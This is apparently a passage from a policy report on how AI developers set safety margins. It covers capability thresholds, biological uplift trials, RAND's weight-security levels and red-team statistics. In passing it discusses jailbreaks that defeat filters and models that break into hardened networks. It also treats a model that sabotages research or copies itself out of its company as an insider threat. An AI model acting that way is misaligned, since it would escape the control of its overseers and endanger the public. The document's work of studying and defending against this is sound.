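The examples in the table are good evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which already included other measurements. They also come from a period when loss changed little. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. Since early 2026 the main training has improved quickly again, and loss has probably become more informative, though nobody knows how long that will last.

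Perplexity is also flawed even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. For example, a model that answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly has a loss of about 0.79 if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when it is correct and 0.001 when it is wrong. A model that answers only 70% correctly has a loss of about 0.52 if those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. The less accurate model has the lower loss, and therefore the lower perplexity, because it is never badly overconfident.

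The alternative is an index built from benchmark results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method behind Anthropic's index, describes how the index combines these results using item response theory, which is also used in many school examinations. The method places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, using the values that best explain which models did well on which benchmarks. A model doesn't have to take every test to get a score. The index does reflect reinforcement learning, but any error in the underlying tests carries over into it. If a weak scaffold or a small token budget lowers the benchmark scores, the index will be too low as well.

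Loss avoids that problem, because it doesn't depend on a scaffold and developers can measure it before they train a model to refuse anything. Developers could therefore use the two measures together. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart, more than a year and a half of progress at 13.6 points a year. If the two models share the same main training, as their losses suggest, the gap roughly measures how much post-training can add to a model. A developer that had just finished a model's main training could use such gaps to judge how large a buffer it needs for later improvements.

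Neither measure shows in advance where the danger begins. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.70 at OpenAI would mean something different at Anthropic. A shared test set would make the numbers comparable only if every company kept it out of its training data, and someone would have to check that. In reply, Kaplan raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

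## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

After Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, it relied on a rule that set no numerical margin. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that each model it fully tested was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. If it could not show this, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stronger safeguards.

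Anthropic's rule shifts the burden of proof by requiring stronger safeguards when a test is inconclusive, whereas a policy that waits for evidence of danger would leave the weaker ones in place. Anthropic expected this to happen often, and warned in a footnote of "a substantial period" in which models might not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule the danger out.

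Requiring a developer to act when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability creates a safety margin without stating its size. Let T be the capability threshold, F the capability floor shown by tests, and H the largest gap between that floor and the model's true capability that the developer still considers plausible. The developer can rule the capability out only while F + H is less than T, so it has to act once F reaches T − H, which makes the margin H. The margin is wide when the tests are poor and narrows as they improve, which gives a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards a reason to test well. But the developer also decides which gaps are plausible, and outsiders can't check H because it isn't written down.

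The rule is harder to follow at the next threshold up. Suppose the two thresholds are at 10 and 14 on some scale and H is 3. The developer strengthens its safeguards when F reaches 7 and again when F reaches 11. If models then become too capable for the tests to measure well and H rises to 6, the trigger points fall to 4 and 8. A model that has demonstrated only 8, which is below even the lower threshold, now needs the strongest safeguards. If nobody has worked out what those are, or the developer can't build them, it must either stop or accept weaker proof.

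Version 2.2 dealt with this by requiring a follow-up assessment. Whenever Anthropic moved a model to stronger safeguards, it also had to show that the model was far enough below the next threshold.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model requires them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing after its previous model improved on some biology tests. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also added monitoring, rewards for people who found ways around the classifiers, and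 better security against theft. It said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, and that it might return to the weaker ones if further study showed they were enough.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic describes the trial in the Claude 4 system card, its report on the models' safety tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average scores were 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. All participants made errors that the graders considered critical.

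Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic judged too close to the lower threshold to rule the danger out. That was reasonable, because the trial was too small to measure uplift precisely. The internet group averaged 25%, and Anthropic gave an uncertainty of 13 percentage points on that figure. If the true average was 20%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would be an uplift of 3.15 times. The upper threshold was less useful, because when the internet group scores 25%, even perfect plans amount to an uplift of only 4 times.

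The other biology tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's pass mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
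| Designing viral DNA that also evades suppliers' screening | success at both for one pathogen | failed | failed |

Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% mark on both virology tasks, so neither task ruled the danger out, but Anthropic released it under the weaker safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards, although its result in the uplift trial was within the acceptable range. In both cases, Anthropic weighed all the test results together with the opinions of outside experts, some of whom reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. This is a sensible way to treat noisy evidence, but it means the published thresholds did not determine the size of the safety margin.

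Anthropic had less evidence for ruling out the next level, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. On creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. The test had no clear pass mark, and Anthropic treated it as weak evidence because comparing each model only with the last can hide a gradual approach to a threshold. The models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six sets of computational biology tasks. An outside expert who questioned Opus 4 over two days thought it was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and unlikely to give other experts a worrying amount of help. Much of the argument therefore relied on Opus 4's similarity to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged to be far below the threshold.

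Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards, so it had no response prepared if it could not rule out that level. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating from a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it had ASL-3 models.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind took a similar position in August 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had for cyberattacks. Google thought Deep Think gave useful technical help at some stages of an attack but not consistently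 at all of them.

All of these companies could respond to doubt by adding filters and monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them. If that developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it has to withhold the model. This is why OpenAI trained a test version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible a few weeks before releasing the model.

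### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests, so Anthropic wrote that it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to help a novice complete laboratory work.

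A test that nearly every model passes provides almost no information. If 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass, a pass raises the odds that a model is dangerous by only about 6%. Biology exams had been approaching this point. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models went from scoring mostly below experts in early 2023 to clearly above them on most public multiple-choice tests. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model scored 57.4% in April 2026 on a virology test where experts average 22.1%.

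In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that their models could not do harm under close supervision. That argument depends on testing the safeguards as well as the model.

Anthropic could manage the ambiguity internally, because its rule required it to apply the safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, and "we could not rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for that.

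### What trials with novices have found

Anthropic sought better evidence by supporting a large trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. This was almost certainly the trial run by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring such a study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded Hong and colleagues' trial.

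The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted the trial's core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. All of them received safety training and four hours of training on how to use AI, but no other instruction. The models had no safety classifiers.

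*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study of computer-based work, had 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47, who could program, worked either with or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Anthropic had run a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory in 2024. The pilot found no benefit from AI, but the protocols were basic and everyone did surprisingly well.

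| Trial | People | Work | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | written plan | 25% | 63% (Opus 4) | 2.53 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 153 | laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture only | 153 | laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 | computer-based tasks | about 5% | over 17% | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

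The interval for the core laboratory sequence is very wide. The data are consistent with AI cutting novices' success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

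The trial is more useful for ruling out a large effect. Both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62, just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models, so the result is some evidence, though not strong, that the 2025 safeguards were stricter than needed to guard against novices' laboratory work. Anthropic's figure applied to scores for written plans, while the trial measured finished experiments. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never showed a model an image of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

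On computer-based tasks, by contrast, the interval starts at 2.63, about where the laboratory intervals end. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The computer-based figure may still understate what AI could do for a skilled user, because *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that the models working alone often beat novices using them.

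Trials also take too long. Hong and colleagues' laboratory work ran from late June to late August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before it ended. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave this delay as a main reason the evidence remained ambiguous. A trial can show that a precaution was unnecessary for a model few people still use without showing whether the current model needs it.

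*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, forecast the uplift from each new model, and run another trial only as a spot check or when the forecast was close to a danger threshold. Trials would be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. If a trial found no significant effect, researchers would have to test whether the effect was below a stated limit before calling the model safe.

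The forecasting part would be hard to do now, because benchmarks that models have already mastered can't predict much and there are few past trials to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, had reported one. The advice on insignificant results is easier to follow, but developers do not always follow it. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its new model Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small and that its result was not statistically significant and was affected by an outlier, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". Comparing two models with each other can't show how much either helps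 beyond what the internet offers, and a trial this small can't show that the difference between them is negligible. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, these results would not have ruled the danger out.

### From required safeguards to published arguments

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions set a fixed standard of safeguards for each threshold, though the company never fully defined the higher standards. Version 3 instead recommends that developers whose models pass certain thresholds provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, but made some stronger measures depend on what its competitors do.

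The arguments appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. For each kind of danger, a report describes how the harm could happen, what the relevant models can do and what protections are in place, and then assesses the overall risk. A separate roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals that the company intends to meet.

A Risk Report suits ambiguous evidence better than a yes-or-no threshold does, because it can state that a model may have a dangerous ability, that the safeguards would stop most attackers, and that some risk remains. But under the old rule, failing to rule out a capability automatically triggered specific safeguards. Relying on an argument instead gives a company more room to persuade itself that its existing protection is enough.

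*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a rather negative first reaction to the change, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a report would not, even if Anthropic used it to justify a release after finding the risk too high. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. And they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

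Their view of the policy improved as they studied it. They noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They thought it better to admit that a commitment is unrealistic than to leave it in place and break it later. The old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

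They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any rule that relies on a developer's own doubts has this serious weakness. The more the next level of safeguards costs, the more a company gains by deciding that it can rule out the capability that would require them. Version 3 reduces the temptation by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe, which also makes the rule less protective.

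Anthropic has since responded to some of the criticism. According to its change log, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause development when it thinks this appropriate, though it does not promise to do so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### When the next level is also in doubt

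In 2026, it became harder to rule out that models had reached higher capability thresholds, starting with the one for AI research. If a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company's policy at the time required a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which made the decision about the threshold less important.

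In biology, version 3 distinguishes help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated them as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that they fell short of CB-2, though Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. For Mythos 5.1, it again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards from the earlier release.

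Those safeguards were much wider than one would expect from the classification alone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic had therefore kept its verdict that the model was below the higher threshold and put the safety margin into the safeguards. This protects against a mistaken verdict, at least when people use the model through Anthropic's own services, but it also means outsiders can no longer tell from the verdict how cautious the company is being.

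Successive verdicts are also hard to compare, because Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind. By the time of Mythos 5.1, it described a model at the threshold as one that functionally replaces rare expert talent. Trials with novices can't settle whether a model does that. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the evidence depended on evaluations that needed a lot of human labour, and that the newest automated test for this threshold that its authors knew of dated from May. Slow trials, which left the lower threshold in doubt, are therefore becoming the main evidence on the higher one.

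OpenAI faced the same problem in cybersecurity and resolved it sooner. In August 2026, it announced that its forthcoming model Astra had done so well in early tests that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It had rated no earlier model above "High". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

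The doubt had been resolved by 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections before releasing it. Acting while still in doubt had given OpenAI a head start of a few weeks on the danger. But its 2025 framework had no level above Critical, so acting on doubts about a later, more dangerous model would not trigger any further protections.

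## How strong security must be when attackers' abilities are unknown

A developer that decides to strengthen its safeguards must choose how strong to make them. The strength needed depends on who will attack them, and attackers' abilities, like AI capabilities, are known mostly from what has been demonstrated. Defenders learn from the attacks they catch, and states keep their best methods secret.

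Theft is the hardest case because anyone who steals a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, can run it without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take the model back. By 2024 this had happened to at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time.

### Five classes of attacker

The research organisation RAND proposed a common scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale divides attacks into five classes by the attacker's skill and resources. Attackers in each class can do everything those in lower classes can. RAND defined a matching security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5.

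| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular updates, limits on access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
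| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

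RAND gives several reasons to suspect that its estimates are too low. State-backed intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Prices can also overstate the barrier to an attack, because a state that already has an unknown browser flaw pays little to use it again, even if the flaw cost $500,000 to buy or develop.

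A record with no detected intrusions is weak evidence that no intruder is present. If a company has a 20% chance each year of catching a skilled intruder, the intruder has a 64% chance of staying hidden for two years. Two years without a detection would therefore lower the odds that such an intruder is present by only 36%.

### Whether the fifth level is possible

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can now build SL5 facilities for running trained models, using proven technology. The design relies on one-way data links, fixed software and tight limits on who may enter. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a training project whose researchers constantly change the code.

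The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with engineers from AI companies, wants to make SL5 possible for training as well by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*) assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against such an attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the powers SL5 requires, including counterintelligence.

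One measure in the draft is hardware that would physically limit how fast data can leave the area where the weights are stored. It depends less than most measures on guessing how skilled the attacker is. Copying a two-terabyte model takes just over two days at 10 megabytes a second, but about 230 days at 100 kilobytes a second. At the slower rate, even a brilliant intruder would need months, which would give the company time to notice. Such limits also slow legitimate work, and RAND's experts disagreed over whether the benefit justified the drawbacks.

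Guarding the weights does not protect the methods used to make them, which an employee can give away in a conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's five classes of attacker to these methods. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class, even amateurs. Such a leak is less immediately dangerous than stolen weights because the thief still needs data and computing power to train a model, though a state may have both.

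RAND did not intend its 2024 lists as a complete standard, and work on one is still under way. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the Task Force's draft for SL5 (NIST, 2026).

### How developers match security to capability

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm the excluded attackers could do. The choice of attackers therefore depends on capability tests, and if those tests miss an ability that would help a state, the standard also leaves out attackers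 it should cover.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard further. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines sophistication by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has access or can request it. ASL-3 therefore stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

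Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model. It also argued that the few employees who could steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

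The argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because a thief can publish the weights and permanently give everyone an unguarded model, whereas Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds it. Small individual risks also add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the model in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 10% a year, compared with 2% if 20 people have access. This difference illustrates why some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to a few dozen people or fewer. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, counts both sophisticated insiders and capable states among the threats to data centres that train frontier models.

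By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending much stronger security for the whole industry at two higher thresholds, one for help with new chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) and one for automating AI research. It thought developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at both. At the AI research threshold, it also recommended safeguards to restrain malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

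Anthropic has not promised to reach SL4 on its own. For the new-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious projects to find better defences against the best-resourced attackers.

SL4 may also be too low for automated research. Anthropic wants developers to show that even groups backed by top-tier states would not become much more dangerous by stealing the model. But RAND designed SL4 to stop most of those states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues name a company close to fully automating AI research as a main reason to build SL5. SL5 is the more convincing match, since a state would have every reason to make stealing such a model a top priority. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the security level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers.

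Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had weaker public plans in 2025. By Nevo's account, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI later said it had strengthened its protections for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot learn from that statement alone which attackers the protections should stop.

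### One class above the attackers seen so far

A simple way to add a margin is to prepare for attackers one class above the strongest the company has caught. Suppose a company at SL3 has caught criminal groups, which are in class 3, but no state hackers. It decides to build SL4, which will take three years.

| Time | Strongest attackers caught | Strongest attackers actually trying | Security in place |
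|---|---|---|---|
| Now | class 3 | class 4, undetected | SL3 |
| After 18 months | class 3 | class 4 | SL3 |
| After three years | class 4 | class 5 | SL4 |

The company is one level short the whole time. Its margin would have covered the attackers it had failed to notice, or the increase in attackers' strength while it was building, but it had to cover both. If the strongest attackers are already U classes above those the company has caught, and rise by another D classes during construction, a margin of M classes is too small when

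U + D > M.

In the example, U and D are both 1, so a margin of one class fails. It would be enough if the company could detect state hackers reliably or build much faster. (The classes are not equal steps, so this is only a rough guide.)

Attackers can also move from class 4 to class 5 without gaining new abilities. The same states carry out both kinds of operation, and the difference is largely how much priority they give the target. A government could change its priorities within days of learning that a model had become valuable. But the defender may need years to construct shielded buildings and obtain chips with the right security features, which Thiergart and colleagues say nobody can add at short notice.

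A company should therefore choose its security level based on the attackers it expects to face when the security work is finished. If it needs SL5, it can start with the parts that take longest. The Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that had prepared this way would need six months' warning instead of several years', though it would still be exposed if a state attacked sooner.

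### What a failed attack by a red team proves

Companies also test their safeguards by hiring people to attack them. As with capability tests, a failed attempt proves little, because the best attack these testers find shows only the minimum that real attackers can do.

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get around a filter and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 1%, so outsiders who made 10,000 attempts might succeed about a hundred times. Real attackers also learn from one another's failures, which this calculation leaves out.

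Testers can make up for some of this by starting with advantages that attackers lack. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Anthropic wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This target is useful because the company can measure it, but it leaves out skilled people who keep their discoveries to themselves. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the techniques of state hackers, and wants US intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems every three months.

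Anthropic's 2025 policy set no pass mark for red-teaming, partly because the right one depends on how quickly the company can respond to a new jailbreak. This makes sense for misuse, because a company that finds and fixes jailbreaks within hours can tolerate more uncertainty about attackers than one that takes weeks. The same reasoning doesn't apply to stolen weights, because the thief already has the model by the time the company responds.

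### When layers fail together

RAND's answer to unknown methods of attack is to add independent layers of security, so that an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. If an attacker has a probability p of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating all n layers is pⁿ. But a single weakness may defeat them all at once. If this happens with probability c, the chance of a complete failure is

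c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

The table assumes that an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer.

| Layers | No shared weakness | 1% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1% | 2% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.000001% | 1% |

If the layers share a weakness, going from four to eight adds almost no protection. The company would do better to find what the layers have in common. One administrator may control several layers, or one supplier may have made the equipment for all of them. Filters built from the same AI model may miss the same requests. The SL5 draft tries to avoid some of these problems by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities, and two people to authorise critical operations on the weights.

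Layers also help only on the route they protect. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server could make even eight layers useless. RAND sorts 38 methods of theft into nine categories, including stolen passwords, physical break-ins and bribery, and warns that strong defences in one do not make up for gaps in another. If a company had a 95% chance of stopping an attacker in each category, and the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried all nine would succeed 37% of the time.

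### Attackers with AI

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, before AI models could do much of the work. Attackers' access to many unknown software flaws was one reason RAND gave SL4 four layers of security. A model at OpenAI's Critical threshold, such as GPT-6 Astra, may be able to find such flaws without human help. A criminal group with unrestricted use of such a model might gain some of the abilities RAND associated with states.

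A class 3 group that uses AI might reach class 4 for software but stay in class 3 for everything else, because a model can find software flaws but can't enter a data centre or tamper with a shipment of chips. RAND knew it was simplifying when it put skill, money, staff and access on a single scale, and AI makes that simplification less accurate. A company that expects such attackers should strengthen its software defences before its physical security.

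How much attackers gain also depends on which models they can use. The models that broke into AISI's hardened network had their cyber safeguards disabled, but most attackers have only guarded or open-weight models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release openly, was well behind the strongest US models in CAISI's test. That lag gives defenders some time, but someone who stole a frontier model would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and could use the stolen model to attack other companies.

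Defenders can use AI too, but Nevo expects them to adopt it more slowly than attackers. An attacker can try a new tool the day it becomes available, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others before they change an important system.

The attacker may also be the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, though their first draft contains no measures specific to that danger. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models shows that the danger is real. If the model is the attacker, the company's security has to withstand any ability that its tests missed.

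## How other fields set safety margins under uncertainty

Engineers, toxicologists and cryptographers also protect people against dangers they can only partly measure. They set safety margins using a statistical calculation, a rule of thumb, the worst event on record or the best published attack. AI developers could try any of these methods, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

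### Strength, load and the chance of failure

In structural engineering, a beam's safety factor is its strength, meaning the load that would break it, divided by the load it will have to carry. A beam that breaks at 15 tonnes and has to carry 10 has a safety factor of 1.5.

In practice both numbers vary, because no two beams are identical and no two days bring the same load. The reliability index takes this into account. Let R be the strength and S the load, with means μ_R and μ_S and standard deviations σ_R and σ_S, which measure how widely the values spread. The beam fails when S exceeds R. If strength and load are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, and the index is

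β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. If strength and load both follow bell curves, β also gives the probability of failure.

| Mean strength | Mean load | Spread of strength | Spread of load | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
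| 15 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 21.2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.02% |

The first two beams have the same safety factor, but the second is about 280 times as likely to fail. To make it as safe as the first, the engineer has to raise its average strength to 21.2 tonnes.

An AI developer could use the same formula. Protection falls short when the unseen gap G exceeds the margin M, so M corresponds to strength and G to load. If G averages 2 units with a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 4.3 units keeps the chance of failure at 1%. If the standard deviation is 3, the margin has to be 9 units. The developer would first decide what chance of failure it could tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests a similar order, in which developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

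But the developer would need to know the average and the spread of G for models like its own, and the gaps measured so far vary too much to estimate either. They also don't fit a bell curve, since most are modest and a few are enormous. For an arbitrary distribution, the chance of landing β or more standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + β²). At a β of 3.5, that limit is about 7.5%, whereas a bell curve would give a chance of 0.02%.

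### What a calculated probability leaves out

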